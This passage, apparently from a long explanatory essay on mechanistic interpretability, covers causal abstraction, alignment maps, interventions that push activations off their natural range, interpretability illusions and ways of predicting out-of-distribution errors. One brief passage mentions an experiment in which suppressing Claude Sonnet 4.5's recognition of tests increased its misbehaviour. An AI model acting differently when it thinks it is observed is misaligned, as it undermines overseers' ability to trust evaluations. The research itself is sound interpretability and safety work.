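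We can use a linear change of variables to describe the model by *g* and *g* − *n* instead of *g* and *n*. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so *n* is −1 for both. On "the man", *g* is also −1, so *g* − *n* is 0. We now copy *g* = 1 from "the woman" and hold *g* − *n* at 0. *n* must then become 1, so the verb becomes plural, as the hypothesis predicts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature, because it connects a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. In this example, rotating the two activations could raise *n* to at most 0.

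They found such a gender feature in the language model Pythia-1b. It would be easy to expose, because a competent model uses a singular verb after "the woman" without intervention. Their second case is more troubling, because the hypothesis is plausible and the model already gives the right answers.

The language model Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to more than 9, so a one is carried. If the model has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a rotation followed by any reversible linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, and the test succeeded.

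They found that, in these two coordinates, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. In subject-verb agreement, a case they considered genuine, the two corresponding directions lined up. They could also link the carry to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense for a carry.

Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems to need these two coordinates little, if at all. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of a model can compensate when one part is missing, so this test alone is not conclusive.

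They also proved that a linear map can produce a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another direction controls the answer. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter assumptions. They expect the conditions to be common in language models, although they tested only a few tasks.

Woodward's conditions give a reason to reject the gender feature. An intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable it sets, and here the verb changes because we changed *n*. But this objection works only if we already regard *g* and *n* as separate variables. Marcellesi's magician poses the same problem, because the spell looks like part of the explanation until someone separates it from the water. Researchers searching for an alignment map are trying to find out what the separate variables are, so they can't assume the answer.

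### Penalising complicated maps

Another option is to allow any map but penalize it for complexity. The map for the silly algorithm needs a separate entry for every mixed pair, which means 240 entries for 16 inputs and 999,000 for 1,000 inputs. A rotation of two activations needs only one angle, however many inputs there are.

The Pythia experiments suggest that a map's complexity is worth measuring, because we may learn something about a model from the simplest map that fits it perfectly, even where a perfect fit alone is uninformative. A reversible map with eight layers fitted the 410-million-weight model almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only as training went on.

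But researchers haven't agreed on how to weigh accuracy against simplicity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes. A powerful enough probe can memorise the answers, so researchers proposed correcting for how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, or measuring how short a description of the result can be. None of these proposals won general acceptance.

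Interventionism supports part of this remedy. Hitchcock and Woodward reject formulas that are right only at scattered values, and a map that consists of a long table has the same fault. But they don't say how many extra correct predictions would justify a more complicated map.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

A more direct test is to fit the map on some inputs and try it on others. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the non-linear map on sentences containing only names they had not used for fitting, its accuracy was low. The map had learned something about particular names, not a general way to find the model's record of the order of names.

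The choice of new inputs for testing a map matters a lot. The non-linear maps did well on new combinations of familiar names, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues' map for the carry did well on pairs of sums not used to fit it. Most studies test on a random sample of the same sort of input, which would have missed both problems. A map should at least work for names, objects or numbers not used to fit it, if the proposed algorithm is supposed to handle them.

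Geiger, Harding and Icard rely mainly on this remedy. They think it would be hard to ask for more than causal abstraction provides if we wanted to explain only a fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one network at one moment. But we have seen only a small sample of what a network does. We also want to know how it will behave after further training, and we often have only a vague idea of what counts as the same task.

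Suppose a child can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If she uses the three-gate circuit, she should also be able to do it with arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell the two directions apart. If she fails, we would conclude that what we took to be her representation of sameness represents, at best, the sameness of shapes and faces.

Of the remedies, this one comes closest to following from interventionism. Woodward requires a generalization to hold under some range of changes, and Hitchcock and Woodward prefer one that holds under a wider range. A map that stops working when the names change does poorly by this standard. But their account doesn't specify how wide the range must be, so researchers still have to decide which new inputs an explanation should cover.

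Geiger, Harding and Icard add that whether a map carries over to new inputs will depend on how the network learns, so training history matters even in the causal abstraction view. Knowing what kinds of code gradient descent tends to produce would give us a good reason to allow some maps and forbid others, but it would not show which algorithm a particular network uses.

### Asking what the network represents

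Some philosophers would count only operations on real representations as computation, following Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria for whether part of a system represents a property in some task. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property.

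The carry feature in Llama meets the first criterion because its coordinates separate sums with a carry from sums without one. It also meets the second if "use" means only that changing the coordinates changes the answer. Removing the coordinates is a stricter test of use, and the feature does badly on it. This test is itself an intervention, so an interventionist can adopt it without a new theory of representation.

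The criteria are less helpful if we decide what a part represents from its causal role. We find that role by aligning the network with an algorithm, so a contrived map also gives us contrived representations. To rule these out, we would need to add an independent account of what activations represent to interventionism. The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests speaking of a representation only when it plays a central part in how the system deals with new cases. In practice, this again means testing on new inputs.

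### Simplicity and being hard to vary

When several explanations pass every test so far, researchers could choose between them the way scientists choose between theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the qualities that philosophers of science have recommended for this purpose. They give special weight to simplicity, being hard to vary, and success with data that nobody had when the explanation was made. They regard these qualities as signs that an explanation is true, not just convenient.

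One can measure an explanation's simplicity by the number of things it mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. The length of a description also depends on background theory. For example, numbers arranged in a circle are easier to describe with angles than without them.

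The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula. For an explanation *E*, let

*hv*(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*),

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed results and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. The explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this quantity.

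We can apply the formula to the map for the silly algorithm, measuring both terms in bits. If we delete one entry of the map, we have to guess whether the network will answer yes or no, which lowers the first term by one bit. But the entry took more than one bit to write down, because it specifies exact activations as well as an answer. Deleting it therefore raises the score, so the map is not hard to vary. A rotation of 100 activations takes as many as 4,950 numbers to specify, which is a lot for a handful of tests. But that number stays the same as we add tests, so the rotation eventually has the higher score if its predictions continue to be correct.

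Ayonrinde and Jaburi take these standards from several accounts of scientific explanation, and Woodward's theory of causation doesn't contain them. The standards help reject contrived maps, but several models can still meet them equally well. For example, the three circuits for hierarchical equality with objects that are 0 or 1 each have three gates of the same kind, so neither simplicity nor being hard to vary favours one over the others.

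New data can distinguish these circuits. Suppose we allow a third object, 2, and give the hand-built network the input (0, 1, 0, 2). It outputs yes, as the original circuit predicts, because the objects within each pair differ. The circuit that compares the first object with the third predicts no, because those two match while the second and fourth do not. On (0, 1, 2, 0), the network again outputs yes, but the circuit that compares the first object with the fourth incorrectly predicts no.

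## Do altered activations show how the network normally works?

An intervention may put the network in a state that no input produces, which can't happen when researchers only test an explanation on new inputs. The network's response may then come from a pathway that is inactive whenever the network runs normally. The result would be true of the altered network but could mislead us about how the network works without the intervention.

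Some interventions produce only activations that a real input could also produce. In the hand-built equality network, for example, copying the first pair's activations from the run on (1, 0, 0, 0) into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1) puts the first layer in the state that the input (1, 0, 0, 1) produces. The two pairs vary independently, so every combination of their activations is one that some input produces. Activations in a trained network rarely vary so independently.

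### Mixing two normal states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the inputs of one class produce states that fill a disc of radius *r*. Measured from the centre of the disc, one input gives (*r*, 0), at the right edge, and another gives (0, *r*), at the top. If we keep the first coordinate of one state and the second coordinate of the other, we get (*r*, *r*). Its distance from the centre is

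√(*r*<sup>2</sup> + *r*<sup>2</sup>) = *r*√2 ≈ 1.41*r*,

so it lies well outside the disc, although both of its coordinates are normal.

This is the worst case; if we pick both states at random from the whole disc, a little over 9% of the mixtures land outside it. Grant and colleagues prove that a convex shape (one without dents or holes) contains all such mixtures only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others, as with the two pairs in the equality network.

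Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move the activations of language models. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions. Sparse autoencoders replace activations with a reconstruction. The third method is a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many directions to use. They compared altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the points in one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other.

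For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between comparable sets of natural activations. This was true even for the sparse autoencoder, whose reconstruction is supposed to leave the activations unchanged. As Grant and colleagues point out, these distances don't show that any published explanation is wrong, because the difference may not affect later layers.

### Harmless and harmful departures

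Suppose the next layer uses two activations only by subtracting one from the other. Adding 100 to both takes them far outside their normal range, but nothing later in the network changes. If later layers use only the sign of an activation, changing it from 3 to 0.2 also makes no difference, even if 0.2 never normally occurs with the other activations' values. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless to many claims. Adding 100 would not be harmless to a claim about either of the subtracted activations alone, because it changes both.

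A departure is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In Grant and colleagues' example, a layer has four activations, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>4</sub>, and the next layer has three units:

*u*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(0.75*a*<sub>1</sub> + 0.25*a*<sub>2</sub> + 0.5*a*<sub>4</sub> − 0.5),

*u*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*a*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5),

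*u*<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> − *a*<sub>3</sub> − *a*<sub>4</sub>).

The network puts an input in class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and otherwise in class B. Each class has two inputs. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>4</sub> | *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, *u*<sub>3</sub> | Class |
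|---|---|---|---|
| One A input | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Other A input | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| One B input | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Other B input | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| One B input, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Other B input, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

The intervention works on both B inputs, but on one of them the whole effect comes from *u*<sub>3</sub>, which is zero on every natural input. If the researcher looks only at whether the intervention works, she might wrongly conclude that she has found how the network recognises A.

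Grant and colleagues suggest moving an altered state to the nearest point between the natural A states. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the effect disappears. They take this as confirmation that the effect came from the departure. But no input produces this midpoint either, and the network puts it in class B even though it lies between two A states. Staying between normal states therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will respond normally.

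An altered state can also look harmless in every context a researcher tries and be harmful in another. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to their example, along with a number from the context that raises C's score. On natural inputs, this number has to exceed 1.25 before the network answers C. After the intervention that activates *u*<sub>3</sub>, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the intervention only with the number at 0.5 would not notice this change. Grant and colleagues recommend testing an intervention in several contexts and reporting how far it moves the activations, since nobody can test every context.

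### Keeping the search close to normal activations

Another remedy is to penalise abnormal states while searching for an alignment. Suppose an intervention on the equality network should leave the first pair equal and the second pair different. Grant and colleagues average the activations on natural inputs with these values and use the average as a target, *t*. If *h*′ is the altered state, the corrective loss is

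½‖*h*′ − *t*‖<sup>2</sup> − ½cos(*h*′, *t*),

where the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. They add this to the ordinary loss of distributed alignment search, with a weight that sets how much it counts.

They tried it on the experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model compares prices. When they gave it a small weight, the altered activations moved closer to natural ones and interchange intervention accuracy did not fall.

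Grant and colleagues also trained a small network on ten artificial classes and used a modified corrective loss instead of the ordinary one. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy was above 99% with either loss. The losses differed more when the alignment was fitted on one group of classes and tested on another, where the corrective loss did better. The distance during fitting accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group. So abnormal states may be a practical warning that an alignment will not carry over, at least in simple networks.

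Grant and colleagues warn that smaller departures do not rule out hidden pathways. Their example also gives a reason for caution about the target, because the network does not classify the average of the two A states as A.

### Dormant directions

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that distributed alignment search itself can wrongly identify a hidden pathway as the network's own. Their simplest network takes a number *x* and has three hidden units with values *h*<sub>1</sub> = *x*, *h*<sub>2</sub> = 0 and *h*<sub>3</sub> = *x*. Its output is 2*h*<sub>2</sub> + *h*<sub>3</sub>, which always equals *x*.

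*h*<sub>1</sub> is disconnected, since changing it never affects the output. *h*<sub>2</sub> is dormant, since changing it would affect the output but it is always zero. We can run the network on input 1 and copy in various values from its run on input 5.

| What we copy | *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub> | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| *h*<sub>1</sub> | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
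| *h*<sub>2</sub> | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| *h*<sub>3</sub> | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Copying *h*<sub>1</sub> or *h*<sub>2</sub> alone does not change the output, but copying the value along the diagonal halfway between them works perfectly. The two runs differ by 4 in *h*<sub>1</sub>, which carries information about the input but is disconnected from the output, and by 0 in *h*<sub>2</sub>, which is dormant. They therefore differ by 4/√2 along the diagonal, entirely because of *h*<sub>1</sub>. Moving the state that far along the diagonal adds 2 to both units. The change in *h*<sub>1</sub> has no effect, but the change in *h*<sub>2</sub> gives it a value it never has in an ordinary run and adds 4 to the output.

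Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small as it completed a sentence in which John gives a bag to Mary. Earlier research suggested that some attention heads pass on which name came first, and that later heads use this to copy the right name. An MLP layer between these two groups of heads, a block of ordinary hidden units, seemed to contribute almost nothing. This layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in it are disconnected from its output.

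They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name order in the MLP layer and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Then they copied activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

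| What they copied | Fall in preference | Share of wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Part of the direction in the MLP layer cannot affect the output by itself, yet removing that part eliminates most of the direction's effect. Copying the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests, so they accept it as a real representation of name order.

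They found similar directions for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Copying the activation along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but copying the whole MLP layer's activation hardly changed its preference between the two cities. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

### Illusions or facts about the network?

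In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as "simply facts about how networks work" and think a good method ought to discover them.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion would reject *h*<sub>3</sub>, the one unit everyone agrees carries the signal. In the small network, raising *h*<sub>3</sub> by 2 and lowering *h*<sub>2</sub> by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so this combination is disconnected, and *h*<sub>3</sub> overlaps with it. When they remove the overlap and copy the remainder from the run on 5, the output rises only from 1 to 1.8.

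This result depends on the direction's length. Removing the overlap shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues did not stretch it back to its original length. Makelov and colleagues do, which returns the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected stretching to make the drop larger. The supposedly illusory diagonal also gives 5 with stretching and 2.6 without it, so neither version of the test singles it out in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction depends on the choice of axes in this small example, because a rotation turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. They say that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

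The rest of the reply concerns the experiments. In the experiment on names, the intervention made the network give the wrong name in 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. A large fall in preference may matter little, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so three with an effect of this size could together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that the experiment on facts fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. A direction fitted this way need only support the algorithm "return the other answer", which explains nothing. This criticism seems right, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which was tested on new names and sentence templates.

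Both teams agree about where GPT-2 small stores the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, it reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The teams disagree about what to call the effect in the MLP layer. The best evidence on this comes from copying the whole layer, a test that uses no learned direction. If the layer normally passed on the order of the names, copying it should have moved the answer towards the wrong name, but it did not.

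### When a part has more effect than the whole

Copying only the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than copying the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. Suppose the output is 3*a* − 2*b*, and both *a* and *b* are higher by 1 on the source input. Copying both raises the output by 1, while copying only *a* raises it by 3. The effects of the parts, 3 and −2, add up to the effect of the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this holds approximately for any division of a state into perpendicular parts, so a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when copying the rest moves the output the other way.

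The ordinary loss in distributed alignment search keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so the search tends to select parts like *a*. In one small language model, intervening on the learned direction for whether a film review is positive moved the answer 2.98 times as far as replacing the entire review. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the loss, using the effect of replacing the input as the target, and this removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

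Intervening on the learned direction sometimes has an effect where copying the whole state has almost none. In a sentence ending "I felt very", intervening on a direction at "very" in one layer moved the answer about half as far as replacing the whole input. Copying the whole state there moved it by at most 4% of that amount, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz advise against treating such a result as evidence that the network uses that location. They recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole state alongside the effect of every learned direction.

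This comparison is easy to run, and it would have given reason to doubt the direction in the MLP layer of GPT-2 small. But it measures only the size of an effect. In the three-unit network, copying along the diagonal gives an output of 5, the same as copying all three units, so the comparison doesn't reveal the problem. A larger effect than the whole also doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. The direction in the residual stream had a larger effect too, but Makelov and colleagues had other evidence for it.

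### Backups and redundant causes

An unusual state can also hide a cause. Suppose a unit has the value *a*, a later unit has the value *b* = ReLU(1 − *a*), and the output is *a* + *b*. In an ordinary run *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the output is 1. If we set *a* to 0, *b* rises to 1 and the output is still 1. We might conclude that the first unit does nothing, although it normally produces the whole output and the later unit is only a backup. GPT-2 small seems to have backups for the heads that copy the right name. Makelov and colleagues also cite a study in which Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that normally dormant components compensate in this way in large language models.

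We can expose the backup by setting *a* to 0 and holding *b* at its normal value of 0, which makes the output 0. The network would never reach this state by itself, but the result correctly shows what the first unit normally does.

With redundancy, by contrast, both components are active all along. Suppose two units each have the value 1 and the network answers yes if their sum is at least 1. The answer changes only if both units are set to zero. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, because each cause is enough on its own. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research has adopted David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation without attending to its known problems. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither unit caused the answer, and experiments that change one component at a time will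 miss both.

Changing components together solves this in principle, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) traced the effects of all 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer, a model of single cells, and found 1,393,850 significant connections to later features, 27 times as many as an earlier selective search. Kendiukhov found the redundancy named in the title by removing features in combination. Testing every pair of features would take more than 8 million experiments, and every group of three about 11 billion.

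Mueller also argues that dependence does not always pass along a chain. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. She ducked because of the boulder and survived because she ducked, but she would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early component of a network may affect a later one that affects the output, even though changing the early component would not change the output.

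Researchers who keep only components that affect the output will therefore miss some steps. In the small language model Pythia-70M, earlier work had found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but nothing that led into it. Mueller searched for whatever affected that feature, rather than for what affected the output. This search found early features for particular numbers, then features for sequences of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. It also found a feature for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the test sentences more than the general mechanism. Including every such link would soon make the explanation too large to follow, so Mueller suggests testing on more varied text to decide which to keep.

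### Strengthening and blocking features in large models

Both problems affect studies of much larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) divided Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations into features and drew graphs of how the features lead from a prompt to an answer. They treated these graphs as hypotheses and tested them by altering the features.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports experiments on prompts that ask for the opposite of a word. The researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", the features for "small" with those for "hot", or the features for one language with those for another. According to a review of the paper, these replacements worked well but could require about four times the usual activation. Grant and colleagues cite the same paper for experiments that multiply features by up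 to 15, and they suspect that such large changes take a model far from its normal states.

Redundancy could explain why the features have to be so strong. Suppose four groups of features each represent the word "small" with a strength of 1, and a researcher replaces one group with features for "hot". At normal strength, "small" still outweighs "hot" by 3 to 1, and "hot" outweighs "small" only when its strength exceeds 3. If Claude works this way, a fourfold increase overcomes the remaining copies through the normal pathway. But a hidden pathway that opens only at high activations would also produce a threshold. Researchers could test between these explanations by looking for smaller shifts in the probability of the new answer at normal strength, which the redundancy explanation predicts.

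If the replacements had only overloaded the model, it might have produced nonsense or changed its answer at random, but it would have been unlikely to give a fitting synonym in the right language. The results are therefore good evidence that the features represent roughly what Lindsey and colleagues think they do, but weaker evidence that the features at their normal strength account for most of the answer.

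In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call the J-space, a set of representations of things a model is ready to put into words but may not say. According to Anthropic's summary, patterns in this space causally mediate performance on reasoning tasks, although they are smaller than the model's other representations. For instance, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

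In another experiment, the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space at all. It could still hold an ordinary conversation, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. The surviving abilities are evidence against general damage, which would probably have affected grammar and fluency too. Blocking other sets of directions of the same size would be another useful check.

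Anthropic concludes that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. The blocking experiment shows that the model can do these things without the J-space, but it doesn't show whether the J-space normally plays a part in them, since a backup may have taken over when the researchers blocked it.

### When an unusual state is a fair test

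Woodward's conditions on interventions do not require the new value to occur naturally. Nailing a barometer's dial in place was a fair test, although dials are not normally nailed. Likewise, to find out what the first unit normally does in the network with a backup unit, we had to put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself, which a rule allowing only natural states would forbid.

So an interventionist can reasonably defend using unusual states, and the defence is complete for claims about control. For example, the experiment by Makelov and colleagues shows that changing a certain direction in GPT-2's MLP layer weakens the model's preference for the right name. An engineer who wants to steer a model needs to know such things, even if the pathway was idle before the intervention.

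The defence is not enough to support claims about how a network normally reaches its answers. Pulling the handbrake stops a moving car, but that doesn't show that drivers usually stop this way. To show that a network normally uses a pathway, researchers also need evidence from ordinary runs. They can check whether the proposed variable changes between ordinary inputs, whether the units that respond to the intervention are also active without it, and whether copying the whole component has a similar effect.

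These checks don't require a different theory of explanation, because the two claims about the MLP layer concern different interventions. The first is about what would happen if somebody moved the layer's activations along the learned direction. The second, that the layer normally passes on the order of the names, is about what would happen if the layer alone received the activations it has when the names come in the other order. Copying the whole layer showed that the second claim is wrong.

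The same distinction matters for the experiment that weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. The rise in misbehaviour shows how the model behaves with altered activations. Before concluding that it would also misbehave more in real use, we would want to know whether those activations resemble the ones it has when it takes a situation to be real.

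## How far does an explanation hold when inputs or weights change?

People usually want to apply an explanation of a network to inputs they haven't tested, and to the same network after more training. Hitchcock and Woodward consider an explanation deeper if it holds under a wider range of changes, which is a reason to measure that range. We can calculate it exactly for a very small network.

### The range of the three-gate circuit

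The hand-built network for hierarchical equality gives the wrong answer when both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other. To see why, let *a* be the size of the difference between the first two objects and *b* the size of the difference between the last two. The output is

ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)),

and the network answers yes when the output is zero. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.001, both pairs differ, so the three-gate circuit predicts yes. But |*a* − *b*| is 0.999 and 0.99(*a* + *b*) is 0.99099. The output is therefore 0.00801, and the network answers no.

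In general, if *a* is the larger difference, the output is above zero when

*a* − *b* − 0.99*a* − 0.99*b* = 0.01*a* − 1.99*b* > 0,

which means that *a* is more than 199 times *b*. If the second pair matches, *b* is zero and the network correctly answers no, however small *a* is.

We can tell from this what will happen on inputs nobody has tried. The circuit describes the network perfectly if the objects are whole numbers from 0 to 199, but not if 200 is also allowed. Multiplying all four objects by a thousand makes no difference, because the ratio stays the same. If each object is a random number between 0 and 1, the prediction is wrong for about one input in 150. A researcher who measured only the average would correctly report an accuracy of 99.3%, but wouldn't know from that figure which inputs will fail.

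### Agreement on one more input

Nobody can do this calculation for a large language model, so researchers test an explanation on a sample of inputs. However many they test, the next input may be different. For example, we can add a unit to the hand-built network with the value

ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>4</sub> − 4)

and add its value to the output. If every object is 0 or 1, the sum is never more than 4, so the new unit stays at zero. The circuit still passes on all sixteen inputs and in all 256 combinations of base and source for each gate. On (2, 2, 2, 2) both pairs match, so the circuit predicts yes, but the new unit has the value 4 and the network answers no.

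Every scientific generalization faces this problem, including the gas law, and nobody rejects the gas law because of it. A second problem is more specific to causal models. Suppose a network has two inputs, and its output copies the first and has no connection to the second. If the two inputs are equal in every test, a high-level model in which the second input determines the output will pass every test, even when we also intervene on the unit between input and output. The model fails on the input (1, 0), where it predicts 0 but the network outputs 1.

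Restricting the model to cases where the two inputs are equal would make all its predictions correct, but it would still have the wrong input as the cause. Exposing the mistake requires changing one input without the other, which means going outside the original set of inputs. New test inputs are therefore most useful when they separate factors that always occurred together in the original set.

### Predicting when a language model will be right

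Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing a model's mechanism on familiar inputs helps predict which unfamiliar inputs it will get right (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*). They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used five tasks, each with two kinds of altered prompt.

| Task | What the model has to do | How the prompts changed |
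|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that occurs only once | Names of ancient Chinese poets; a reworded question |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two others | A different currency; typing errors |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Labels in Japanese; example cities all from one country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on; an extra option claiming that A is correct |
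| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passages; a reworded question |

These changes leave the task the same, but all of them made the model less accurate. For example, rewording the question about names lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%.

For each task, Huang and colleagues took a high-level model from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to locate its variables. In the task about cities, the variable is the country. Their main method is counterfactual simulation.

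1. Collect familiar inputs that the model gets right.
2. Run the model on the new input and save the activations that carry the variable.
3. Copy these activations into runs on several of the familiar inputs.
4. Measure how well the resulting outputs match what the high-level model predicts.

Suppose the model outputs France as the country for Lyon. To predict whether this answer is right, the method copies the country variable from this run into runs on other cities. If their outputs change to France, the Lyon answer came through the usual mechanism, and the method predicts that it is right. If they don't, the model probably reached the answer in some other way, and the method predicts that it is wrong.

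Their second method, value probing, needs less computation. They train a simple classifier on familiar inputs to read the variable's value from its activations. For a new input, the score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. A low score often means the activations lie close to the border between two values, so the model may not clearly represent either.

They compared these methods with two that ignore the mechanism. The simpler one uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using activations from a convenient place such as the last word of the prompt.

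The measure of success is the AUC-ROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. If the right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83. The table shows results for four of the ten kinds of altered prompt, with the best of several ways to calculate the model's confidence.

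| Altered prompts | Accuracy before and after | Model's own confidence | Probe on the last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names of Chinese poets | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Example cities from one country | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Misleading extra option | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten kinds of altered prompt, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% in AUC-ROC over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. On familiar inputs the mechanism mattered much less, and the probe on the last word did better than counterfactual simulation in three of the five tasks. Many activations helped predict mistakes on familiar inputs, but most stopped being useful when the prompts changed. The ones that remained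 useful were largely those that affect the model's answers.

A further experiment varied the size of the change. The model's accuracy hardly fell when the example cities all came from Vietnam, but it fell from 90% to 72% when they all came from Suriname. Over the same range, the AUC-ROC of the model's confidence in its first few words fell from 0.90 to 0.69, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

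This is good evidence that knowing a network's internals can help us predict its outputs. Counterfactual simulation changes activations, while the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested only read them. It also predicts whether an answer is right, which we can't find out just by running the model.

The method misses some mistakes because a model that has learned a false fact can pass that fact through the usual mechanism. The test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so more of the warnings would be false alarms for a model that is right 96% of the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their search assumes linear codes and that people had to propose the high-level models. MMLU covers subjects from law to algebra, and the high-level model describes only how Llama chooses among the options, not how it works out the answer. On familiar MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation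 did slightly worse than the model's own confidence.

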